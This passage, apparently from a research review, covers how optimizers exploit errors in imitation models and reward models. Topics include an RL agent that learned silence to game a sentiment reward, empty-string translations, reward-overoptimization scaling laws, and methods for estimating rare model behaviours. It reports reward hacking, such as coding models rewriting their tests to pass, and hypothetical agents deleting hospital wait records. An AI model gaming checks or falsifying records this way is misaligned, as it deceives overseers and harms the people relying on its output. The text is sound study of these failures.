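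They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They replaced it with a hard KL budget for the whole conversation, which the agent could divide among tokens in any way. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. They discarded one 10-nat run because its agent earned much less reward than the others, so the remaining six runs show what successful optimization does but not how often it succeeds.

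With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, which the classifier scored as neutral, so each empty reply received a reward of 0.5. Silence raised the total reward because rewards were summed and silent exchanges used few tokens. If a warm exchange took 60 tokens for a reward of 0.9, and a silent one took 10 tokens for 0.5 (invented figures), a 256-token conversation could fit four warm exchanges, totaling 3.6, or 25 silent ones, totaling 12.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies.

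A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change of spacing and couldn't guarantee silence. The agent still used nearly all of it to push the conversation towards empty replies, with moderate success. In both cases, most of the budget use came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget.

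Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that people who fine-tune language models should track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts. Each cell gives the share of comparisons won by the agent named first, then by its opponent, with a 95% margin in percentage points.

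| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent and plain Mixtral | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10-nat agent and plain Mixtral | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20-nat agent and 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

Margins of this size imply about 300 comparisons per cell. The margins cover variation between transcripts but not between training runs, of which there were only six. The table is good evidence that more optimization made the teacher worse and simpler, but it doesn't show how often human teachers behave like this.

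### The 1-in-22,000 guess

The claim that the agent moved further from people than from the imitator depends on a guess. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, an agent that always behaves this way is more than 10 nats from the source of the data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. The guess is reasonable, but they didn't count silent teachers in any set of conversations.

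The figure of 22,000 also fits the runs less well than it seems to. It applies to an agent that has a budget of 10 nats and is silent in every conversation, but the 10-nat agents were silent only some of the time. If such an agent were silent in 70% of conversations, silence alone would put it more than 10 nats from people only if people were silent in fewer than one conversation in 3.8 million. The clearest silence came from the 20-nat agents, for which the equivalent of the 22,000 figure is e^20, or about 485 million. Human teachers may well be silent that rarely, but it is much harder to be sure that they are.

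Mixtral learned from text, which can include blank worksheets, script templates and damaged transcripts where a speaker's name has nothing after it. After four empty turns in such a document, a fifth may be likely. If so, Mixtral's probability for silence could be accurate for its training data and still far too high for a teacher. A designer who wants the system to behave like a teacher has a problem either way. But only an error relative to the training data would support the theorem's explanation, which is that the imitator can't rule out behaviour its source never shows.

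Cohen and colleagues acknowledge another gap between the theorem and the experiment. In the theorem, the optimizing policy is simple because "search for actions with high U" is a short instruction. Silence is probably the best policy for the sentiment reward, but it is simple because it consists of nothing. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether near-optimal policies tend to be simple. It also didn't include an unprecedented event like the one in the theorem, since the teacher started from an ordinary conversation. The runs do show that a small KL budget can move an imitator into a simple pattern, which it then continues with almost no additional KL divergence.

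A quantilizer would have chosen silence less often. If Mixtral's probability for a silent conversation were exactly 1 in 22,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 choosing among whole conversations would pick silence at most 0.45% of the time, while an optimizer with a KL budget of 10 nats could pick it every time.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* likened the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The same reader suggested checking that the agent's output looks normal at every scale, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole text. The silent teacher supports this suggestion, because each blank line looks probable after the previous one but a one-sentence summary of the conversation looks bizarre. Other commenters questioned whether an agent should stay near human behaviour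 at all. One pointed out that people can sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if it takes steps that no person would have taken. So even strong evidence that people never do something wouldn't show that it is harmful.

### Empty translations

A search had exposed strange probabilities in a machine-translation model several years earlier. A translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and the software looks for a probable one. It normally uses beam search, which builds the translation word by word and keeps only a few of the best partial sentences at each step. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote an exact search instead. Their program could abandon any partial sentence already less probable than the best complete one, because adding a word can only lower a sentence's probability.

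Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on 2,169 sentences, translating from English to German. For 51.8% of them, the model's most probable translation was the empty string. BLEU, a standard score for overlap with human translations, was 30.3 with a beam of ten and 2.1 with exact search. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and these misses made the system usable. Other model designs had the same fault, and their most probable translation was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. The fault was worst for long sentences, and the empty string was the most probable translation for nearly all those of more than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the original, many of the most probable ones were still far too short.

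Ordinary search had produced no empty translations, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the problem. The same can happen to anyone who tests an imitator with a weaker optimizer than the one that will eventually use it.

This search looked for high probability rather than high utility, though, and an output can be the most probable one without the model overestimating its probability. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but that sequence will almost never occur. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why random draws from a language model so rarely produce its most probable text. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations for each of many sentences. On held-out data, the empty string appeared at least once for 7%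 to 29% of sentences, depending on the languages, and for those sentences it appeared about 1.2 times on average. Overall, that is roughly one draw in 12,000 to one in 3,000. The random translations matched human ones fairly well in length and word use, while the beam-search translations matched them less closely.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model's most probable output can be a bad one. For example, suppose a data source chooses among 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, but replaces one abstract in a trillion with one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then far more probable than any single good abstract, and a perfect model must reproduce those probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues also ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, and found that the empty string was its most probable response to 70.7%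 of 1,000 prompts. The share was 16% and 7.7% in two versions that other developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. These results are compatible with overweighting but can't establish it, because nobody knows how often the sources of the training text would have given an empty response.

Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, trained translation models on data with no empty translations, after removing any they found from the 4.5 million English and German sentence pairs. The true frequency of an empty translation in the training source was therefore zero, but the models gave the empty string an average log-probability of between about −9 and −13. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities range from roughly 1 in 8,000 for German to English down to 1 in 400,000 for Chinese to Japanese.

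This is a measured case of overweighting that would barely affect a held-out score. In the German-to-English model, the misplaced probability adds about 0.00013 nats to the loss on each sentence. The same model's loss on a correct 20-word translation is about 8 nats, some 60,000 times as much. Yet a quantilizer built on this model, with q = 0.01 and a utility function that happened to favour short translations, would return an empty translation about 1.3% of the time.

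Shi and colleagues traced the misplaced probability to their models' use of one end-of-sentence marker for sentences of every length. The marker is common in the data, and the models could not fully suppress it at the first position, where it never belongs. They gave it more probability there when the length of the translation was less predictable. Label smoothing, a training technique that reserves some probability for wrong words, made the problem worse mainly by lowering the probability of correct translations. When the researchers gave each sentence length its own end marker, the log-probability of an empty German-to-English translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7. With a very wide beam search, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

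## What reward overoptimization shows and what it leaves open

The examples of silent teachers and empty translations came from learned base distributions. Researchers have run far more experiments on errors in the other half of a limited optimizer, its utility function. Developers often train this function on data too. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Optimizing against a reward model tends to improve the answers at first and then make them worse, which is called reward overoptimization.

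### A model in place of human judges

Observing the decline requires judging answers throughout optimization, which is expensive if the judges are people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the judge. They treated this "gold" model's score as an answer's true quality and used the model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the labels and kept the other 10,000 for validation. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N or by RL, and tracked the gold score.

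The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the optimized model's KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α and β are fitted coefficients, and this β is not the weight on a KL penalty. The best-of-N gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain would peak at an N of about 150 and reach zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it accurately predicted the results when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gain began to fall.

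Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were a normally distributed gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would still rise under optimization, though less than the proxy score, because the optimizer would select partly for high noise.

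For imitators too, accuracy on the samples an optimizer selects can't be inferred from accuracy on ordinary samples. A proxy's validation loss is fixed before optimization starts, but its error on the selected answers depends on how hard the optimizer selects. Validation loss may still be a fair way to rank proxies. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this in the gold scores at N = 1,000.

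RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Adding a KL penalty to RL had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change could substantially alter a model's behaviour while adding little KL divergence, as Cohen and colleagues later saw with the silent teacher.

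The pattern also appears outside this artificial setup. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on medical questions with a weak grader reached its best score on an outside benchmark at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, the model was still improving at the end of training.

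### How much optimization the preference data supports

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln n, K),

where n is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. There are two limits behind this formula. If the rewards of the base model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, an optimizer that moves K nats away can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Meanwhile, n comparisons involve at most 2n answers, and the best of that many random answers beats the average by at most about σ√(2 ln 2n). The lower limit applies. (The full result also discounts comparisons that have no bearing on the prompt at hand.) A KL budget much larger than ln n therefore offers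 no further improvement and risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-N could reach. The predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in that peak, and about 95% to 96% when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels. A curve using ln n without the square root fit almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant. The data therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic returns more firmly than the square root. Under the proposed law, doubling the number of comparisons from 300,000 would raise the achievable gain by less than 3%.

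One base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, generated all the answers, and the theory assumes that the base model's choices don't depend on reward. The law therefore describes how an optimizer exploits gaps in what a reward model has learned, but not what happens when the base model gives too much probability to the answers the reward model overrates.

### What best-of-N theory takes from the base model

Best-of-N is subject to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a class of methods including best-of-N, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimization increases. If it rises and then falls, a designer can look for a single best N.

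The base model affects where that turning point lies. Suppose one hospital manager in a million would delete the records of the longest waits, but the imitator gives this a probability of one in 10,000, and no other action has as high a utility. Best-of-100 built on the imitator deletes the records 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. With an accurate imitator, the figures would be 0.01% and 1%. The theorem holds in both cases, but the imitator's error makes deletion as likely with a hundredth as many draws.

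*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes the base model. It bounds how far best-of-N falls short of the best possible answer, using the reward model's error and a quantity C, which is one divided by the base model's total probability for the highest-scoring answers. For deleting records, C is 10,000 with the flawed imitator and a million with an accurate one. A smaller C gives a tighter bound, so the flawed imitator looks better. This happens because the bound measures usefulness by comparing the optimizer with an ideal one that maximizes true reward. It doesn't compare the optimizer with what people do.

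Aminian and colleagues tested a strong and a weak reward model with the same small language model as the generator. With the weak reward model, quality fell at large N. Choosing randomly among the draws, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be chosen, reduced the decline.

### Two errors in one formula

An optimizer can exploit a utility function that scores a bad action too highly, or an imitator that gives it too much probability. Both appear in the solution to KL-regularized optimization. With b as the price of divergence, it is

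P\*(a) = M(a) × exp(U(a)/b) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no other distribution P does better, rewrite the objective, expected U under P − b × KL(P, M), as

b × ln Z − b × KL(P, P\*).

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when P equals P\*. So P\* is the optimum. For any two actions,

P\*(a₁)/P\*(a₂) = [M(a₁)/M(a₂)] × exp((U(a₁) − U(a₂))/b).

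*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training image generators, uses this ratio to show how a misleading reward can favour the worse of two images. If two actions have equal utility, the exponential is 1, so their relative odds are the same as in the base model. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this known result to reward hacks, where a model earns its reward without doing the task. Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 to every answer it accepts, including some wrong ones. At the optimum, wrong answers to a given problem make up the same share of the accepted answers as before optimization. Quantilizers also preserve these odds if both actions rank above the cut-off, and so does best-of-N if it breaks ties at random.

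An imitator's error therefore passes straight through. If the imitator overweights an action by a factor of r relative to the alternatives, the optimized odds of that action are r times too high, whatever the values of U and b. It's also possible to express the error in units of utility. Writing M(a) as r × H(a), where H is the human frequency, gives

M(a) × exp(U(a)/b) = H(a) × exp((U(a) + b × ln r)/b).

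If the imitator overweights an action by a factor of r, the effect is the same as using an accurate imitator and adding b × ln r to the action's utility. This added utility shrinks as optimization gets stronger and b falls, while a mistake in the utility function stays the same size. The exception is an action that people never take but the imitator gives some probability, because no finite addition to its utility would have the same effect.

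If deleting the records has a utility of 1, every other action has a utility of 0.5, and b is 0.05, the exponential factor is exp(10), as in the earlier calculation for a KL penalty. It again raises a deletion probability of 0.0001 to about 69%. It would raise the true human rate of 0.000001 to only about 2%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

| b | Deletion rate with the imitator's probability (0.0001) | Deletion rate with the true human rate (0.000001) |
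|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 96% | 21% |
| 0.025 | 99.998% | 99.8% |

The odds differ by a factor of 100 in every row, but the difference matters most in the middle of the table. In the bottom row, the utility function dominates so strongly that even a perfect imitator provides no protection. At b = 0.05, the imitator's accuracy determines whether deletion is usual or rare. The imitator's error there has the same effect as adding 0.23 to the utility of deletion, yet it raises held-out loss by only about 0.00009 nats.

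These figures assume that M stays fixed. He and colleagues periodically replace the base model with a recent copy of the optimized one, so that a low base probability doesn't hold back a good image. This is hazardous for a system that relies on the base model for restraint. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at b = 0.05 would give the same result as one at b = 0.025, which is the bottom row.

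### Training can change the odds

The formula describes an exact optimum, but RL adjusts a neural network in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that the odds still hold under such training. Zhang trained small coding models for 400 steps without a KL penalty, rewarding them based on either a few weak tests per task or about a hundred stronger ones. Some programs passed the weak tests but failed the stronger ones. Their share of the rewarded programs was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow. An audit found that about half of these programs were wrong, while the rest reflected faults in the tests. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

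Zhang also drew 16 programs per task from the base model before training and counted those that passed only the weak tests. This count predicted well which tasks would reward such programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The result is encouraging for testing base models before optimizing them, although the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the mistakes were common.

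Li and colleagues found that the odds can also shift considerably. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. Before RL, wrong answers made up about 13% of the accepted probability, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, RL cut this share to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share after RL averaged 16% over ten runs and ranged from 2% to 56%. At a higher learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

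This happens because a network uses the same parameters for every problem. Rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the network more likely to give that answer on others, and problems where the check rejects that answer have the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems where the check accepted a wrong answer no longer mattered. They also compared two ways of correcting the check that removed the same number of errors, and the resulting true accuracies differed by up to 38 percentage points. Accuracy depended more on whether the corrections covered mistakes the model tended to repeat than on how many errors they removed.

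For an imitator, this suggests that the odds formula can understate the danger of a trick that works everywhere. Wiping a log improves the recorded wait in any hospital on any day, so an optimizer that learns to do it in one situation may also do it in others.

### Experiments that change the base model

All the overoptimization studies above vary the reward or the amount of optimization. Gao and colleagues also briefly varied the base model, comparing models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, both fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The larger model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same as the smaller model's. If the larger model was the better imitator, that did little to prevent overoptimization. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and nobody measured how often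 people would have written the selected answers.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to varying the base model alone. The models had to combine numbers to reach a target and write the solution into a file. They could also edit a second file, which contained the test, so a model could earn the reward by rewriting the test to pass everything. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% cheated, and then ran the same RL with the same flawed reward.

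More cheating in the demonstrations led to earlier cheating during RL. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating rate eventually reached about 80% in every condition. With the fewest cheating demonstrations, the rate levelled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. In the other conditions, it levelled off at 45% to 52% for both Qwen models.

Even a smaller share of cheating demonstrations can matter. In a separate set of about 15,600 demonstrations, 1.2% contained cheating that the model writing them had produced unprompted. After training on this set, Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated, but after RL it cheated more than 96% of the time. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating demonstrations and repeated the same RL, cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B didn't learn to cheat even with the contaminated set, so a few bad demonstrations don't always have this effect.

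A large rise in cheating can be consistent with the odds formula. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its attempts at every problem, and solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time. Cheating then accounts for 2% of the accepted answers to an easy problem and 91% of those to a hard one. Before optimization, nearly all accepted answers come from the easy problems, so cheating makes up just 4% of accepted answers overall. Once every answer is accepted, both kinds of problem count equally and cheating makes up 46%, though the odds on each problem haven't changed. This can't fully explain Khalifa and colleagues' results, because preserving the odds would have made correct solutions more common too, and in some of their models correct solutions became rarer. Parameter sharing may account for the difference, since rewriting the test works on every problem.

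Other experiments change the base model's probability of doing something desirable. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to raise or lower a model's probability of a target behaviour before RL. A model first taught a correct derivation reached about 85% exact matches after RL, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely produced the full derivation and so had little reward to learn from. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes 2025 work that altered the mix of pretraining data and found that RL concentrated on whatever patterns that mix had already made likely. Practical RL can thus miss behaviour that is too rare in the base model, even if the exact optimum would choose it almost every time. This gives some protection against an imitator's smallest errors until someone uses a better search.

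These experiments vary the base model's probability for a behaviour, which isn't the same as varying its error. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the cheating was in the demonstrations, so a perfect imitator would have reproduced it. To isolate the imitator's error, an experimenter would keep the demonstrator's behaviour, the utility function and the optimizer fixed and change only how much the imitator overweights a bad action.

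Measuring the optimizer more closely is no substitute for measuring how often humans take an action. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no one can tell from the training record alone whether a check is accepting wrong answers, because the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. The same reasoning applies to an imitation model. The optimizer uses M and U but never the human frequency H, so its logs would be identical for two populations that behave differently.

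Shi and colleagues' test of new end-of-sentence markers comes closer to isolating the imitator's error, because the markers changed the model's probability for an empty translation while the true frequency of empty translations stayed at zero. But they searched for probable translations, so the result doesn't show how much the same correction would have helped against an optimizer seeking high utility.

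## Searching for high-utility actions that the imitator overweights

Since an optimizer's logs contain no human frequencies, a tester who wants to catch an imitator's errors has to begin with a list of suspects. Let x be a situation and S a behaviour, meaning a set of actions that amount to the same thing, such as every way of wiping the arrivals log. The tester is looking for pairs of x and S that meet three conditions:

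- The actions in S have a utility above the optimizer's cut-off in x.
- The imitator's total probability for S in that situation, M(S), is high enough for the optimizer to pick S at a rate that matters.
- People seem to do S far less often than the imitator predicts.

Computation can settle the first two. The third is a guess at this stage. A judgment that "no manager would do that" is enough to put S on the list, because measuring how often people actually do it is a separate task.

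To estimate the cut-off for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the tester draws 10,000 actions from the imitator and notes the hundredth-highest utility. The smallest M(S) that still matters depends on the optimizer. The table applies the limits worked out earlier, which are M(S)/q for a quantilizer and e^−K for a KL budget of K nats. Its last column is about 3/M(S).

| Optimizer | Outcome to rule out | Smallest M(S) that allows it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing S |
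|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Picks S 1% of the time | 0.0001 | 30,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Picks S once in 10,000 decisions | 0.000001 | 3 million |
| KL budget of 10 nats | Always picks S | 0.000045 | 66,000 |
| KL budget of 20 nats | Always picks S | 0.000000002 | 1.5 billion |

### One behaviour, many wordings

As before, M(S) is a total over every version of the behaviour. A language model's probability for a complete text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026). If the tokens of a 500-token plan have an average surprisal of 1 nat, the plan's probability is e^−500, or about 1 in 10^217. Every plan of that length, even the most ordinary, would fall below the values in the table's third column, so a tester who screened texts one at a time would pass any imitator.

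The sum can still be large, because 100,000 log-wiping scripts, each with a probability of one in a billion, have a total probability of one in 10,000. An empty translation is unusual because it has only one wording, so researchers could read its probability directly from the model.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* when they measured how likely models were to reveal certain information. Computing the probability of one exact sentence takes a single pass through the model, but it leaves out every sentence that conveys the same information in a different order. So in some experiments they sampled whole answers and counted those that contained a telltale keyword, which took far more computation.

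Adding up the probabilities of the wordings requires a rule or classifier that decides whether a text belongs to S, and someone has to think of S first. A tester can postpone that step by searching for a broader event, "utility above the cut-off", and checking for it automatically with U. The tester needs to read the qualifying actions and sort them into behaviours only after the search.

### Running the optimizer

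The search that takes the least effort is to run the optimizer that will be deployed and read what it picks. If M(S) is 0.0001 and q is 0.01, S makes up 1% of the quantilizer's picks, so 300 picks have a 95% chance of including it. Each pick uses about 100 draws from the imitator, so the total is still 30,000 draws, but U filters out 99% of them before anyone has to read them. This search can also find behaviours nobody thought of in advance, as long as the reader recognizes them as odd.

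This method covers only one situation at a time. A thousand situations would take 30 million draws and leave 300,000 picks to read. The empty translations also showed that the tester's optimizer has to be as strong as the deployed one.

Repeated sampling can reveal many harmful answers that a single answer per request misses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models on 313 requests that a safe model should refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, taking the most probable token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. The number of samples also affected which of two models looked safer.

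### Importance sampling

When actions in S are too rare to sample directly, the tester can use importance sampling. The tester draws from a different model, called the proposal, that produces these actions often, and then corrects for the substitution. Each draw a that lands in S counts as M(a)/G(a) instead of 1, where G(a) is the proposal's probability for a. The average count over all draws estimates M(S).

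Suppose the imitator wipes the log with probability 0.0001, while a copy with a hint added to its instructions does so half the time. About 250 of 500 draws from the copy will wipe the log, with an average weight of 0.0002, so the estimated probability for the imitator is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. With 500 draws from the imitator itself, there is a 95% chance that none will wipe the log.

The proposal has to cover every version of S that the imitator might produce. Suppose the hint makes the copy write deletion scripts, but the imitator would mostly wipe the log by restoring an old backup. The tester will then see hundreds of hits and get an estimate that is too low, with no sign of the error in the data.

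Wu and Hilton (2024), *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, is an early study of such methods for language models. They fed random strings of tokens to small models with one to four layers and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They first measured the true frequencies with about 4.3 billion runs for each model and type of string, then chose tokens that were the top prediction for between one in a billion and one in 100,000 strings. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

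Two of their methods were versions of importance sampling, which looked for strings that produced the token. The others fitted a distribution to the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer) and extrapolated into the tail. Importance sampling did better. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, Wu and Hilton's loss was

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

On the four-layer model, the better version of importance sampling had an average loss of 1.48, compared with 2.16 for the better extrapolation method and 2.62 for guessing the same number every time. Its estimates were still rough, even after the researchers had adjusted each method's outputs using known answers. A loss of 1.48 is about what a tenfold overestimate or a nearly fourfold underestimate would produce.

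Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when examples are hard to find. They describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. One can still easily estimate the output's probability by treating the hash as random.

Their set-up varied the input at random, and the model answered deterministically with one token. In an imitator test, the situation is instead fixed, the randomness comes from the imitator's own sampling, and the event to estimate is a whole high-utility plan. The proposal distribution therefore has to generate plans instead of inputs. The extrapolation methods don't transfer directly, because they use the activations behind a single token and a plan has hundreds of tokens.

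Angell and colleagues fixed the prompt, sampled complete answers from an altered copy of the model that was more prone to the behaviour, and used a judge model to decide which answers showed it. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 samples drawn directly from the original model, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities near 0.0001, and the advantage was greatest for the rarest behaviours. But they left out prompts for which direct sampling had found no examples of the behaviour, so the comparison provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for probabilities well below 0.0001. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the developer of an imitator would have.

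They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. These rewordings often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most effective rewording raised it from about one in 7 million to one in 700. A low M(S) for one description of a busy morning is therefore weak evidence that M(S) is also low for another description of the same morning, so the search has to cover phrasings as well as situations.

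Rewording also provides a check that needs no human data. Managers presumably act the same way after reading two memos that differ only in phrasing, so the human frequency H(S) is the same for both. If M(S) differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two memos, the imitator must be wrong by a factor of at least 100 on one of them. The imitator might be underestimating the behaviour on one memo rather than overestimating it on the other, but the behaviour should still go on the list.

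### Multilevel splitting

Another approach breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose an imitator writes plans for clearing a backlog of hospital paperwork, U is the number of cases cleared, and the tester wants the probability of a plan that clears at least 400. With invented figures, a tenth of plans clear 100 cases, a tenth of those clear 200, a twentieth of those clear 300, and a fiftieth of those clear 400. The probability is the product:

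0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00001.

With 1,000 independent draws at each step, or 4,000 in all, the estimate would have a standard error of about 29%. Plain sampling would need about 1.2 million draws to do as well.

The hard part is sampling plans that have already passed a level. The usual method is to copy the plans that passed and vary the copies in a way that keeps to the imitator's probabilities. For text, a tester could cut each plan at a preset point, let the imitator write a new ending, and keep the result if it still passes the level. The copies resemble one another, so the true error is larger than 29%.

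Splitting also assumes that passing each level brings a plan closer to the event. One way to clear 400 cases is to delete the backlog, and deletion may have no halfway version. Plans that clear 300 cases honestly could fill the later levels, while the few plans that would have ended in deletion are dropped early. To find such behaviour, a tester would want to start with several kinds of plan and not select among them by utility alone.

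Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, split partial texts instead of finished ones. They start many texts from the same prompt and pause at checkpoints to sort them into groups. They then copy texts in small groups and drop some from crowded groups, keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, if 2 of 1,000 texts land in a group, each with a weight of 0.001, and the group is expanded to 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.00002. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts whose score passes the threshold. It is correct on average however the texts are grouped, but bad grouping makes it more variable.

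They tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, using a classifier to score how toxic each story was. For one prompt, the chance that a story's score passed the threshold was about 1.24 in 100,000, a reference estimate based on only about 13 hits in a million plain draws. With the best settings and 14,336 draws per run, the average over 40 runs was within a few percent of that estimate. A single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 times the probability. The method was about as accurate as plain sampling with roughly twice as many draws, a useful but modest gain.

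Grouping the partial stories by toxicity score alone was worse than plain sampling, with an efficiency of 0.38. It worked best to group them by the model's activations early on and by toxicity score later, when there was enough text to judge. The utility of a half-written plan is probably as uninformative as an early toxicity score, especially if the harmful step comes at the end.

Every text comes from the original model, so a tester can reuse the texts after changing the threshold. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for another prompt, the estimate from one version of their method stayed within 4% of the reference. Two methods that had learned a proposal for the old threshold gave estimates about 60% too low. Reusing the texts helps when comparing several values of q, since each value has its own threshold.

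### Which way an estimate errs

Underestimating M(S) hides overweighting. Suppose people do S once in a million decisions and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.0001, so the overweighting ratio is 100. A tenfold underestimate of M(S) makes the ratio look like 10, and with an estimate of zero, S doesn't look overweighted at all. An overestimate does less harm, because a tester who follows it up with plain draws will find the mistake.

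Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published a scoring rule in July 2026 that lets testers set this preference. The penalty for an estimate p̂ of a true probability p is

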